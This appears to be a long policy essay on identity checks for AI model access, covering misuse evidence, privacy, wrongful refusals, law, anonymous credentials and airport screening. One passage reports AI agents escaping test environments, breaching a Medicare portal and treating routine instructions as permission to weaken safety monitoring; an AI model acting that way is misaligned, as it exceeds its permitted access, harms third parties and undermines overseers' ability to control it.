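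An identity check can only enforce the access policy a company already has, so a company sometimes identifies a customer correctly and serves it anyway. 蕃新聞, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that OpenAI and Google confirmed they sell AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The sales were legal, and OpenAI says it allows some companies with Chinese ownership to use its services from countries it supports. Anthropic's own rules would require it to refuse the same subsidiaries.

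### The missing measurement

None of these cases shows how many attackers gave up when they saw a request for ID. They are also a biased sample, because companies choose which ones to publish and can't report attackers they never noticed. No public study appears to compare misuse before and after an AI company introduced verification.

Companies could do such a study fairly easily. OpenAI, for example, could have introduced organization verification for a random half of new API customers in April 2025 and compared confirmed misuse per thousand accounts in the two halves. It would have had to monitor both halves equally and count attackers who moved from one half to the other. Comparing one year with the next would give much weaker evidence, since models, attackers and detection all change.

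Black-market prices are an indirect measure of how well the checks work. The average price of a traded AI account doubled in 2026, according to Techzine's summary of a Google report. Verification and bans could have made accounts scarcer, but it could also be that buyers want them more because the models have improved, or that sellers now offer better accounts. Techzine had earlier described a campaign that resold stolen access at 40 to 60 percent below the retail price, so attackers who could buy from it didn't face much of a barrier.

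### What phone and bank rules achieved

More than 150 governments require people to register prepaid SIM cards, usually to help the police trace criminals. Mexico began doing so in 2009, when kidnappers and extortionists often used anonymous phones. Customers could register by text message with a number from the national population register, so the system collected identities but did not verify them well.

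Mexico repealed its requirement to register prepaid SIM cards in 2012. The GSMA, the trade association for mobile phone companies, reports in *The Mandatory Registration of Prepaid SIM Card Users* (2013) that daily extortion calls had risen by 40 percent and kidnappings by 8 percent between 2009 and 2010. Mexican lawmakers concluded that criminals did not use phones registered in their own names, and that a register could lead the police to a victim of identity theft. The GSMA found no empirical evidence from other countries that registration had reduced crime.

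This doesn't prove that registration was useless. The figures compare one year with the next in Mexico alone, where organized crime was getting worse, so crime might have risen even faster without the register. The GSMA's members also pay much of the cost of registration, so they have an interest in criticizing it. Mexico's Supreme Court struck down a second register, which would have collected biometric data, in 2022, but the country began another round of registration in January 2026.

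The lesson about borrowed and false identities applies to AI almost unchanged. But a phone company connects a call without knowing that the caller is demanding a ransom, whereas an AI company can usually scan the request and have the model refuse it. The Mexican experience is therefore a good guide to what happens when a company records names and does little else, but it is weak evidence about verification combined with monitoring.

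Banks do monitor their customers, but the results are still discouraging. In *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), Ronald Pol, a money-laundering researcher, estimated that criminals generate about $3 trillion a year and that authorities recover about $3 billion, or 0.1 percent. He put the cost of compliance at roughly $300 billion a year, about $100 for every dollar recovered.

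The weakest part of Pol's estimate is the total amount of criminal money, which nobody knows. But if the true total were only a tenth of Pol's figure, authorities would still recover just 1 percent of it. *Does Crime Still Pay?* (2016), a report by the European police agency Europol, used a different method and reached a similar result, estimating that EU countries confiscated about 1.1 percent of criminal proceeds. A better objection is that Pol's estimate counts only the money authorities recover and leaves out crimes that never happened because the criminals couldn't find a bank. The controls may prevent much more than authorities recover.

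The comparison with AI is also loose because a bank that misses a suspicious payment may let the whole sum through, leaving the authorities to find it. An AI developer that misses one request may still catch later ones, and a long attack usually takes many. But banks have had decades to improve their checks, and the law requires them to report suspicious customers. If they catch so little, a newer and mostly voluntary system shouldn't be assumed to do better.

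Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman (2012) measured more precisely how well private firms carry out identity rules. For *Global Shell Games*, they posed as consultants who wanted an untraceable company and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms that set up companies for others, in 182 countries. Of the firms that replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification and 22 percent asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in the United States and other rich countries did worse than those in tax havens.

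The 2024 cloud proposal would have required resellers to check their customers. Many firms will skip a check that costs them business unless somebody tests them. A developer could test its own resellers cheaply by sending them test customers, and would learn more from how the resellers respond than from their written promise to follow the rules.

### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose an AI company has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to malicious users. It asks everyone for ID, and the check stops 60 percent of the malicious users and wrongly refuses 1 percent of the other users.

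Suppose a company has 10 million users, 1,000 of them malicious, and its check stops 600 of the malicious users but also refuses 1 percent of everyone else. That is 99,990 legitimate users refused, or about 167 for every malicious user stopped. A refused account picked at random has a 600 in 100,590 chance, or about 0.6 percent, of belonging to a malicious user. A failed check is therefore very weak evidence that someone is dangerous, even though the check stops most malicious users.

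The result depends heavily on who has to take the check:

| Change to the example | Malicious users stopped | Malicious users missed | Legitimate users refused | Refused per malicious user stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 400 | 99,990 | 167 |
| The check stops 90% | 900 | 100 | 99,990 | 111 |
| It wrongly refuses 0.1% | 600 | 400 | 9,999 | 17 |
| 10,000 users are malicious | 6,000 | 4,000 | 99,900 | 17 |
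| Only 20,000 flagged accounts take it, 500 of them malicious | 300 | 700 | 195 | 0.65 |
| Only 5,000 applicants for a riskier model take it, 50 of them malicious | 30 | 20 | About 50 | 1.7 |

Turning away fewer honest people improves the ratio far more than catching more attackers does. Checking only flagged accounts improves it most, but this misses 700 of the 1,000 malicious users, including 500 that the monitoring never flagged. The company can accept that for an ordinary chatbot, but it makes sense to check every applicant for access to a model that helps write exploits.

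The example overstates how well the check works because it gives each attacker only one attempt. If the 600 who fail try again with the same 40 percent chance of success, 240 of them get in, bringing the total to 640. After a third attempt, the total is 784, so a check that stops 60 percent of attempts keeps out only about 22 percent of attackers. A company can prevent much of this by recognizing people who try again and by making each new identity expensive to obtain.

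The harm that checks prevent also depends on which attackers they stop. Checks that stopped 600 amateurs but missed the best-funded criminal group would cut the number of malicious users considerably but the harm much less. Skilled attackers are probably more likely to pass. But there may also be fewer of them, and AI now lets some amateurs do what recently took a skilled team, so keeping amateurs out prevents more harm than it used to.

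### Models and agents that no customer check covers

An attacker who can't get past the check can use an open-weight model instead. Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best of these, Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3, 2026 (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). The gap may be wider for hacking, where the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026).

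If Epoch's gap between closed and open models holds, a hacking skill that first appears in a closed model in January will be available in an open model, without any check, by July or August. A strict check on the closed model can still be worthwhile, because software makers can fix many flaws in half a year. The check also continues to restrict access to abilities that only the newest closed models have. But it stops being useful for any particular ability once open models have it too, so a company should ask whether a check introduced for last year's model is still worth the trouble it causes.

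Some attackers have already switched to other models. Techzine reports that a group linked to China runs open-weight models on computers it has broken into, so companies that monitor their APIs can't see its requests. The life-science platform that Anthropic banned used a competitor's model for questions that Claude would refuse. But the Chinese groups that OpenAI banned in June used ChatGPT even though they could have run a Chinese model locally, and OpenAI couldn't tell why. ChatGPT may have been more convenient, in which case even a modest obstacle might have made them switch.

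The fake accounts may be shortening the gap. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of training its models on Claude's answers, although it is hard to say how much this contributed to any one model. If it contributed a lot, a failed account check at Anthropic also helps people who will never open an Anthropic account.

Identity checks don't help when the developer's own AI does the harm. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped test environments and hacked other systems, Reuters reported in December 2026. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). When a developer is testing its own agent, there is no applicant to refuse or account to ban, so the developer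 has to confine the agent, monitor it and tell victims quickly. Monitoring can also fail. In October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, ABC News reported.

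## Protecting personal data and people wrongly refused

Even a check that stops few attackers collects passport and face scans from many honest people and refuses some of them by mistake. Whoever runs the check has to decide how long to keep the data, who may see it, and what customers can do if the result is wrong.

### Where the data goes

When a founder of Marlpit Security, the invented Lisbon firm, verifies her identity for OpenAI, her ID photo and selfie go to Persona. Persona tells users that the business requesting a check can see their documents and decides how long to keep them. To find out when Persona will delete her passport photo, the founder therefore has to ask OpenAI.

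Persona may also collect information that users never submit. Persona's *Processor Privacy Policy* (2026) lists credit bureaus, phone companies, government records and social media among its possible sources. Fortune reports that researchers found 269 checks in Persona's software. Each business chooses which checks to use, and the help pages of OpenAI and Anthropic don't list which ones they use.

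The clearest statement about how long OpenAI's data is kept comes from Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, who wrote that OpenAI's limit was one year. The security researcher celeste (2026) published ten emails exchanged with Song in *the watchers, pt. 2*. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) gives no fixed period for identity data, and CyberInsider points out that Anthropic's privacy policy does not either. ConductAtlas's comparison of the old and new versions of Anthropic's policy shows when the company may give data to the authorities.

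| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the ID and selfie | Persona; OpenAI doesn't say whether it also keeps copies | Persona; Anthropic says it keeps no copies | Persona, mainly in the United States and Germany |
| How long after an identity check | No fixed period published; one year, according to Song | No period published | Face scans go when the check ends or within three years of the person's last contact, as the business instructs |
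| When authorities can get data | When the law requires it, or when OpenAI decides that someone broke the law or its terms | When the law requires it, or when Anthropic believes in good faith that it is reasonably necessary, for example to prevent serious harm | For face scans, when the law, a warrant or a subpoena requires it |

Anthropic promises on its help page to disclose ID data only when the law requires it. Its policy, however, lets the company share personal data without a court order, including to enforce its own terms, and has no exception for passports. Anthropic may follow the stricter promise in practice, but a user can't tell which text would prevail.

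celeste also asked whether the police could get data on people who had failed a check, and through what legal process. Song had not answered when the emails came out.

### How identity documents leak

In October 2025 the chat platform Discord announced that hackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs. The hackers had got into a customer support system through an outside contractor. Discord named the contractor as 5CA, which denied that anyone had hacked its own systems. The hackers claimed to have far more ID photos and demanded a ransom, which Discord refused to pay.

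Many of the victims had sent Discord their IDs to appeal a decision about their age. Discord needed the documents for human review, and the support staff's system was easier to break into than a dedicated verification service might have been. An appeal procedure therefore needs the same protection as the original check, including a deadline for deleting what people send.

Companies can also fail to delete documents as promised. In July 2025 hackers took about 13,000 selfies and ID photos from Tea, an app where women share warnings about men they date. Tea had told users that it would delete verification photos after checking them, but it had kept older ones in a storage system that anyone could access.

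Persona had a much smaller incident in February 2026, when celeste and two other researchers found nearly 2,500 readable source code files on one of its websites. The researchers described the files as code, and Persona's director of security says in *Post-incident review* (Harris, 2026) that the site was a test system with no customer data. He says Persona took it offline within half an hour of its security team hearing about the problem. Some news reports called the files Persona's data, which suggested that they included people's documents. The incident is weak evidence that Persona would leak a passport, but it shows that the company had no clear rule on what its engineers could expose on test systems.

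### Why honest people fail

Some people have no document that a company will accept. The World Bank estimated that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity in 2021. Others have a document they can't renew. Belarus stopped issuing passports at its embassies in 2023, so a Belarusian journalist in exile may have to choose between an expired passport and a trip home that could end in arrest. OpenAI accepts residence permits, which could help the journalist. Anthropic's examples of accepted IDs don't include residence permits, but the list isn't complete.

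Identity checks can wrongly refuse people whose names differ between their account and their documents. Marlpit's founder might have four surnames on her Portuguese ID card and use one at work. A Ukrainian called Олександр may be Oleksandr on his passport and Alexander on his credit card. Software that compares spellings may treat these as different names, though a person can usually tell they are the same.

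A face comparison can also fail when the document is genuine and its real owner is in front of the camera. In 2019, NIST tested face recognition software and found that error rates varied with age, sex and country of birth. With lower-quality photos taken at borders, many programs were more likely to miss a true match if the person came from Africa or the Caribbean. The software has improved since, so these results don't show how often Persona fails today, but they are a good reason for a company to measure failures separately for different groups.

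Song told celeste that more than 99 percent of matches on Persona's lists of sanctioned people and politicians are wrong, and that 20 entries cause over 40 percent of the errors. Someone who shares a name with one of those 20 may be wrongly flagged at every company that uses the lists. According to Song, OpenAI's sign-up screening leaves out the politicians and uses only name, birth date and country. Using so little information protects privacy but makes it harder to tell apart two people with the same name.

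### No second attempt

The chance to retry matters a good deal to people who are wrongly refused. OpenAI lists technical faults among the common reasons for failure, but it offers retries only in some cases and rules out manual overrides.

Developers on OpenAI's forum describe being refused. In *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a developer who wanted to use GPT-5 submitted an ID and a selfie, and the software reported success. The settings page then showed "Identity rejected" and offered no retry. A user in *OpenAI Non-Announcement* failed verification because of a blurry driver's license photo and then got only an expired link. Mike, in *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, writes that Persona verified his documents in August 2025 but OpenAI still denied him access.

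OpenAI hasn't confirmed these accounts, and we can't tell from forum complaints how common such failures are, because people who pass rarely post about it. Mike's refusal may not have been a mistake, since OpenAI can refuse a verified customer for other reasons. But none of the three developers knew what to correct.

OpenAI seems to have been more flexible in the past. A reply in *Callback from Persona ID check does not reach OpenAI* told a user that the support team could review an ID manually or reset the check. If that was OpenAI's practice, the present rule is a choice rather than a technical limit. The company may have wanted to stop impostors from deceiving support staff, which is a real risk. It could address that risk and still allow corrections by having trained reviewers examine the documents and decide.

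An applicant who fails OpenAI's check can keep using what OpenAI already allowed. A Claude user could lose existing access, because Anthropic may ban an account after a check.

### The complaints about Russian passports

Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (October 29, 2026) describes users who lost their accounts immediately after uploading Russian passports. One was living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, a country where Anthropic offers Claude. Anthropic had charged him for his subscription two days earlier. Others lived in Georgia and Armenia. One user appealed without success.

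Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence that a Russian passport alone leads to a ban. Anthropic had not commented when the article appeared and hasn't confirmed that nationality caused the bans. Its published rules restrict Claude by location and don't mention citizenship.

The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026) reports an earlier wave of bans, in which users in Russia began losing their accounts on October 1. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in Russia, so it was enforcing a published rule if those users were really there. The man in New Zealand appears to have complied with that rule.

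Anthropic may have banned these users because it treats a Russian passport as a sign that someone is in Russia. Meduza reports that the bans affected people abroad who had no residence permit elsewhere, which fits this explanation. But Anthropic may already have suspected these accounts for other reasons and asked for ID as a last step. A user in Georgia published a letter that mentions "a large number of signals" and says staff had reviewed them. If that review took place before the upload, it would explain how a ban could follow at once. Some users with Chinese passports passed, although Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China either, so it probably doesn't reject every passport from an unsupported country.

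Anthropic could settle the question by publishing how many Russian passport holders living in supported countries passed its identity check. It could also accept a visa, rental contract or other evidence of where someone lives, since a passport can't prove residence.

Developers have the same uncertainty about OpenAI. In *Organization Verification Policy*, a forum user asked whether Russian IDs were eligible and got no official answer. Another user only suggested trying it, which is poor advice because a failed attempt may be final.

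### The argument for anonymous use

People ask chatbots about abortions, debts, violent partners and their immigration status. A company that keeps both a user's questions and a copy of their passport can link the questions to a named person, and so can a hacker or a government that obtains the records. Journalists need to research subjects without exposing a source, and a record of a dissident's questions may be enough to put her in danger.

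Some people stop asking about sensitive subjects when they think someone is watching. Jonathon Penney (2016) found in *Chilling Effects* that views of Wikipedia articles related to terrorism fell by about a fifth after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. Reading about terrorism was lawful, and readers didn't have to give their names. An ID check for AI access might have a larger effect, though Penney's study can't show how large, because other news could also have affected what people read.

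From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify the identities of users who posted comments. In 2011 hackers took the personal details of about 35 million people from one internet company. The Constitutional Court struck down the requirement in 2012, partly because it found no clear evidence that illegal posts had become less common.

Supporters of identity checks can reply that AI companies don't need to check everyone. A woman who asks about an abortion doesn't need a model that writes exploits, and Marlpit can reasonably give its name to use one. An AI company can leave ordinary chat anonymous and still monitor it for dangerous requests. This answers most of the objection if the list of restricted abilities stays short. But OpenAI's list has already included streaming and image generation, which few people would call high-risk.

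A narrow check can still expose ordinary conversations in the same account. When Marlpit's founder verifies herself to get security tools and later asks about a medical symptom, her name is attached to both. The AI company could keep the verified access in a separate account or project, store the identity record elsewhere, and let staff connect the two only during an investigation. It would still be hard to help an investigative reporter who needs a restricted ability and can't safely give a name. A news organization could apply on the reporter's behalf, but a freelancer in a hostile country may have no organization to do this.

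### What the law limits

The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, protects Marlpit's founder. It lets a company collect only the personal data it needs and keep that data only as long as necessary. The company must tell her how long that is, or at least how it decides. As PPC Land notes, face templates fall into a special category with stricter rules.

A company that scans faces without being legally required to will usually need each person's explicit, freely given consent. A user in *OpenAI - We need to talk about org verification* argues that consent isn't free if refusing means losing access to a model. This argument is strong when there is no other way to verify, but weaker if the company offers an alternative, such as a video call in which an employee compares the person's face with the document without creating a biometric template. If a law requires the check, the company may have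 a legal basis other than consent.

The GDPR also generally protects people from fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where an exception allows such a decision, the person can usually ask for human review and challenge the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score could count as an automated decision if lenders relied on it heavily. By the same reasoning, a failed Persona check might count if OpenAI follows it without its own review. OpenAI's rule against manual overrides would then be hard to defend in Europe. Anthropic says in its policy that it makes no fully automated decisions of this kind.

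It is uncertain whether losing access to an AI model is significant enough to qualify for legal protection, and no court appears to have decided the question. A developer whose product depends on GPT-5 has a much better case than someone who wanted to try it for an evening.

In the United States, the strictest limits on face scans come from state laws. Illinois requires a company to publish a retention schedule, explain the purpose and get written consent before it collects face geometry. The company must destroy the data once the purpose has been met or within three years of the person's last contact with it, whichever comes first. Persona's three-year maximum matches the longest period Illinois allows, but keeping a scan that long could be unlawful if its purpose ended when the person passed the identity check.

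Illinois's biometric privacy law lets people sue for $1,000 to $5,000, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle a class action in 2021, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. Persona asks US residents to give up the right to join class actions. If courts enforce that waiver, few people will have enough at stake to sue alone. Texas has a similar law that only its attorney general can enforce.

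The First Amendment limits what the US government may require, so it doesn't prevent OpenAI from choosing to ask for a passport. It would apply to a law that forced AI companies to identify their users. The Supreme Court has protected both reading and writing without government registration. In 1965 it struck down a law that made people tell the post office in writing if they wanted to receive communist propaganda from abroad, and in 1995 it struck down an Ohio ban on anonymous election leaflets.

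In June 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* to uphold a Texas law that requires age checks on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. The majority reasoned that Texas may keep such material from children and that the burden on adults was only incidental, so it applied intermediate scrutiny rather than strict scrutiny.

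The ruling makes it easier for states to require age checks for sexual chatbots. It doesn't settle whether a state can require them for a general chatbot, most of whose answers children may lawfully read. It also leaves open whether a state can require adults to give their names, which reveals more than a proof of age. Courts haven't agreed whether a chatbot's answers count as protected speech. A law limited to tools that write working exploits would probably be easier to defend than one covering all AI use, because the government could point to a specific danger and the law would leave other uses alone.

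### Proving one fact without giving a name

An AI company often needs only one fact about a customer, such as whether they are over 18, are an approved security tester or already have an account. Persona's *Your identity matters. So does your privacy* describes Checkpoint, a service that can confirm such a fact without sending the company the customer's full identity. Persona still holds that identity, so the customer has to trust Persona.

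Cryptography can remove much of that need for trust. Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a digital credential that proves someone is a real person without revealing which one. Suppose Marlpit's freelancer wants to use one to open a chatbot account:

1. He shows his passport to an issuer, such as a government office. The issuer records that he has received a credential, so that he can't get a second one.
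2. His phone creates a long secret number, *s*. The issuer signs the number in a disguised form, without seeing it, and the signature becomes his credential.
3. When he opens the account, his phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This is a calculation that convinces the AI company he has a valid signature without showing it the signature or the secret number.
4. The phone also calculates a tag, *t* = *F*(*s*, company name), and proves that it used the signed secret number. *F* is a function that always gives the same result for the same inputs, but nobody can work backwards from the result to *s*.
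5. The company checks whether it has seen the tag before. If it hasn't, it opens the account and stores the tag instead of a name.

If the company bans the freelancer and he tries to open another account, his phone will produce the same tag and the company will recognize it. The formula uses a different name at another company and produces a different tag, so the two companies can't combine their records. The issuer knows who has a credential but not where anyone uses it. If the freelancer needs to show that he is an approved tester, the issuer could include that fact in what it signs, and the proof could reveal only that fact.

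The credential protects only the personal data it replaces. If the freelancer pays with a card in his own name, the company can still identify him. A very specific fact can also identify him, since a small country may have only a few approved testers. He can still rent his credential to somebody else, just as a person can complete a selfie check for a stranger. The company could then ban the credential, but it would not learn who had been using it.

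EU law requires every member state to offer its residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, from which they can share selected details. That doesn't by itself prevent companies from linking someone's visits, because a wallet may show the same signature each time. OpenAI and Anthropic don't currently accept digital IDs for identity checks, and customers can't use a wallet with them until they do.

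Investigators would lose the most, because today the police can take a harmful conversation to an AI company and ask for the name on the account. With a credential, the company would have only a tag, and the issuer couldn't match that tag to anyone on its list. The police would have to rely on payment records, internet addresses or mistakes by the suspect. Attackers who fear being traced would also have less reason to stay away, although bans would still work.

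A designer can restore tracing by having the phone attach an encrypted copy of the user's name, which an independent body could open with a court order. But a dissident then has to trust that body and every government that could put pressure on it. Credentials without this feature suit ordinary chat, where the company mainly needs to enforce age limits and bans. The case for a traceable name is much stronger for tools that can be used to attack a power grid.

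### A minimum for fair treatment

The company should first tell a refused customer the reason. Reasons such as "expired document" or "the name doesn't match your account" help an honest person and give a forger very little information. When the company suspects a forgery, it can say so in general terms without revealing how it noticed.

The customer should then get at least one more attempt, as Anthropic already allows, with a different document if necessary. An expired link or a software fault shouldn't count as an attempt or use up the single verification that OpenAI allows each person.

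If the second attempt fails, someone with the power to change the result should review the case by a stated deadline. This need not cost much. If a company checked a million people and one percent asked for review, at ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for one employee. Reviewing bans for misuse takes longer because staff have to read the account's activity, but wrongful bans also do more harm. A paying customer should get a refund for the unused part of their subscription and be able to export their data, as at least one of the banned Russian users could.

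Each kind of data needs its own deletion date. A company can delete the face template as soon as it has a result, but it could keep the ID photo until the appeal deadline, perhaps 30 days, because a reviewer will need it. To stop the same passport from verifying a second account, the company can keep a code calculated from the passport number and a secret key. If the code were calculated from the passport number alone, a thief could calculate the codes for all possible passport numbers and find the match. If investigators may need a name later, the company can keep the name and delete the images.

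AI companies should publish how many people they check, how many they refuse and how many they accept after an appeal. The 2024 cloud proposal would have required providers to report their failed checks to the US government every year, and AI companies could publish similar figures voluntarily. They should break the numbers down by reason and by the country that issued the document, combining countries with very few applicants to avoid identifying anyone. A high refusal rate for one country might come from fraud, poor software or an unstated rule. A high rate of successful appeals would suggest that the company was wrongly refusing people.

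## How far the checks resemble passenger screening

US airport security checks passengers against a list, checks their documents, searches them, offers a faster lane to people the government has vetted, and gives passengers a way to appeal. AI companies now do something like all five. Airport security has a much longer public record of what goes wrong.

### From booking to boarding

Suppose a founder of Marlpit Security, the invented Lisbon firm, books a flight from New York to Chicago. The airline asks for her date of birth, her gender and her full name as it appears on her ID, according to Southwest Airlines' *What is Secure Flight?* Under the rule in the Federal Register's *Secure Flight Program* (2008), the airline normally sends these details about 72 hours before departure to the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the federal agency that runs airport security. The rule also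 bars the airline from issuing a boarding pass until TSA responds.

TSA compares the details with parts of the government's terrorist watchlist. GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, reports in *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025) that intelligence and law enforcement agencies nominate people for the watchlist and that the Threat Screening Center, which the FBI administers, makes the final decision. People on the No Fly List can't board. The government may put US citizens and permanent residents on that list only if it reasonably suspects them of involvement in terrorism and thinks they pose a threat of carrying out an attack. People on the Selectee List can fly after a closer search.

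Checking passengers' names against a list misses any terrorist who isn't on it. After a failed attack on a US-bound flight in December 2009, TSA also began using risk-based rules to pick out passengers who weren't on a list. It now treats every passenger as high, low or unknown risk, according to GAO's *Secure Flight* (2014).

About 94 percent of airport travelers already bring an ID that TSA accepts, the agency told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Since February 2026, the rest can pay $45 for ConfirmID, in which TSA tries to establish their identity another way. This takes 10 to 15 minutes on average, according to the American Association of Airport Executives' *Security Policy Alert*, and travelers who decline may miss their flight. OpenAI has no similar fallback for customers whose ID its software can't read.

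Then TSA searches her and her bags, as it does for every passenger, even those with a clean record. A law passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001 put federal screeners in airports and required them to screen every checked bag for explosives (Congressional Research Service, 2004).

Frequent travelers can get through airport screening faster by joining TSA PreCheck. TSA's *Revision of Agency Information Collection Activity Under OMB Review* (2026) explains that applicants give their fingerprints, identity documents and proof of citizenship or immigration status, and TSA checks them against criminal, immigration and intelligence databases. Most applicants hear back within 3 to 60 days. Members can typically keep their shoes on and leave laptops in their bags. The program had more than 20 million active members by August 2024, according to TSA (2024).

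A passenger who thinks TSA has wrongly stopped or delayed her can complain to a Department of Homeland Security program called DHS TRIP.

| | US airline passengers | Customers of AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The federal government | Each company, with the US government involved in a few sensitive approvals |
| Which list | Parts of the terrorist watchlist | Sanctions lists and the company's own record of bans |
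| Who has to take the check | Everyone | Mainly flagged users, developers who want certain features and applicants for riskier tools |
| Search of contents | Every passenger and every bag | Software scans requests, and staff review some that it flags |
| How often | Before every flight | Usually one ID check, then monitoring while the account is in use |
| What vetted status earns | A lighter search for the same forbidden items | A model that refuses less, often with stricter security and monitoring |
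| How to challenge a refusal | DHS TRIP, with further stages for some people on the No Fly List, or a lawsuit | A retry or an appeal, if the company offers one |

### One list or many

The No Fly List applies to every airline, so someone the government bars from flying with United can't fly with Delta either. The closest thing AI has to this is each company's private record of bans, so a person banned by Anthropic can apply to OpenAI the same day. American companies all have to follow the same US sanctions lists, but those lists usually name people for reasons that have nothing to do with AI.

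AI companies could pool those records, which would make a ban harder to escape but would also spread every mistake. GAO describes several kinds of watchlist error: some innocent people share a name or birth date with a suspect, some are listed because of false information, and some stay listed after their circumstances change. Marlpit's freelancer could have any of these problems. If a thief misused his account and every developer then banned him, he would have to find out which company had started the ban before he could appeal. Companies would therefore need to set up a single place to appeal before adding anyone to a shared list.

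TSA can check everyone's ID partly because nearly all travelers already carry one and expect to show it, while someone asking a chatbot for help with a recipe doesn't expect to. Checking every user's ID would also do little about the main risk in a conversation, which is what the user asks for and which airports handle, in its equivalent form, by searching bags.

### Bags and requests

An AI company monitors requests much as an airport searches baggage. A machine checks everyone's requests or bags, and a person looks more closely at anything it flags. Monitoring and baggage searches can both stop someone who has passed every identity check, so verifying customers does not replace monitoring their requests.

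Passenger screeners have an easier task than AI companies. A gun is forbidden in almost anyone's hand luggage, so a screener only has to recognize it. An AI company can't judge a request for a working exploit by its wording alone, so it also has to know something about the customer.

An AI company that keeps records can look for patterns across months of requests, which is one advantage over an airport search that covers only what a passenger is carrying that day. But it also intrudes much more on privacy, since a year of conversations reveals far more than a suitcase does. This is a good reason to limit how long ordinary conversations stay available for review, and to keep records longer for accounts with access to dangerous tools.

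### Vetted travelers and approved customers

PreCheck and AI access tiers both offer better treatment to people who volunteer for vetting. A PreCheck member gets a lighter search but still can't take a gun on board. Approved security customers of OpenAI and Anthropic, however, get a model that refuses less, and in return they have to accept stricter security or closer monitoring.

A Daybreak Red customer is therefore more like an armed air marshal, the federal officer who protects passengers during a flight, than a PreCheck member. The marshal's job allows them to carry a weapon that nobody else on board may carry. If TSA approves a PreCheck member by mistake, the checkpoint may still find a weapon. A tester whom OpenAI approves by mistake already has the equivalent of a weapon, and only monitoring and the model's remaining limits can prevent harm to a victim. Access tiers should therefore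 require stronger evidence than PreCheck does.

Anthropic's checks on Marlpit are stricter than TSA PreCheck vetting in some ways and looser in others. Anthropic asks Marlpit for proof of the work it does, whereas PreCheck doesn't examine why applicants want to fly. But TSA sends applicants' fingerprints to the FBI, which can keep comparing them with new criminal records for as long as the approval lasts. An AI company has no access to that system and has to take Marlpit's word that it ran background checks on its staff. If a Marlpit tester were convicted of computer crime next year, Anthropic might find out only if Marlpit or a newspaper reported it.

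A government could offer AI companies a limited version of this service for their highest access tiers, telling them only whether an approved person still qualifies. That would fill a gap, but it would also give the government a list of the people who use these tools and some influence over who keeps access. It makes more sense for the few dozen people who test power grids than for everyone who investigates malware.

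### A flight ends and an account doesn't

TSA checks passengers against the watchlist for every flight, so it can stop someone who was added the day before. GAO notes that the scores TSA uses to identify low-risk passengers outside PreCheck also apply only to a specific flight. By contrast, an AI customer may show a passport once for an account that is then used thousands of times, possibly by someone who bought it or a colleague who was given the password.

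Most users would not tolerate taking a new selfie at every login, and software that sends requests all night with nobody present could not provide one. But some AI work has a beginning and an end. When Marlpit tests a client's network, it has a named target, written permission and a finishing date. An AI company could open access for each job, record who gave permission and close the access when the job ends. Marlpit would have more forms to fill in, but a thief who stole its login between jobs would get only an ordinary model. This would suit penetration testing much better than everyday programming, which has no obvious point at which to repeat the check.

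### What happens to people stopped by mistake

US citizens and residents sent DHS TRIP roughly 20,000 complaints between December 2021 and September 2023, according to GAO. Only 289 involved the watchlist. The rest had other causes, such as random selection for a search. In the 289 watchlist cases, the government made no change for 171 people, removed 88 from the watchlist, moved nine to a less severe part of it, and found that it had mistaken 21 for someone else.

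About 41 percent of the watchlist complaints led to a change or revealed a mix-up, which suggests that a company with no appeals process would leave many mistakes in place. The error rate for the whole list may be lower, because people with good grounds are more likely to complain, and some of the 88 may have belonged on the list when the government added them.

AI companies could also copy a remedy from DHS TRIP. A traveler whom TSA keeps confusing with a suspect can get a redress number to enter when booking, and TSA can add the traveler to a list of people it has cleared. People who share a name with someone on a sanctions list could get a similar number from Persona, which screens names for many businesses, and use it at all of them.

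The government is much less forthcoming about the No Fly List. It generally neither confirms nor denies that someone is on the watchlist, because doing so could expose an investigation. US citizens and residents who were not allowed to board a flight can ask whether they are on the No Fly List and, where possible, learn why. Nine people asked during the period GAO studied. By the end of that period, the government had moved one of them to a less severe list, and the other eight were still waiting. AI companies rarely have intelligence sources to protect, so they have less reason than the FBI to withhold this kind of information.

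### Few entrances

The biggest difference is that everyone who boards an airliner at a US commercial airport has to pass through a checkpoint in person. AI providers each set their own rules, and nobody screens the people who run a model they can download. Someone whom OpenAI refuses can still run an open-weight model at home.

A would-be hijacker also has alternatives. Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, concede that deterring an attack on an aircraft might only move the violence elsewhere, and add that the same is true of any successful measure against terrorism. Aviation security is still worthwhile because airliners are unusually dangerous when hijackers control them.

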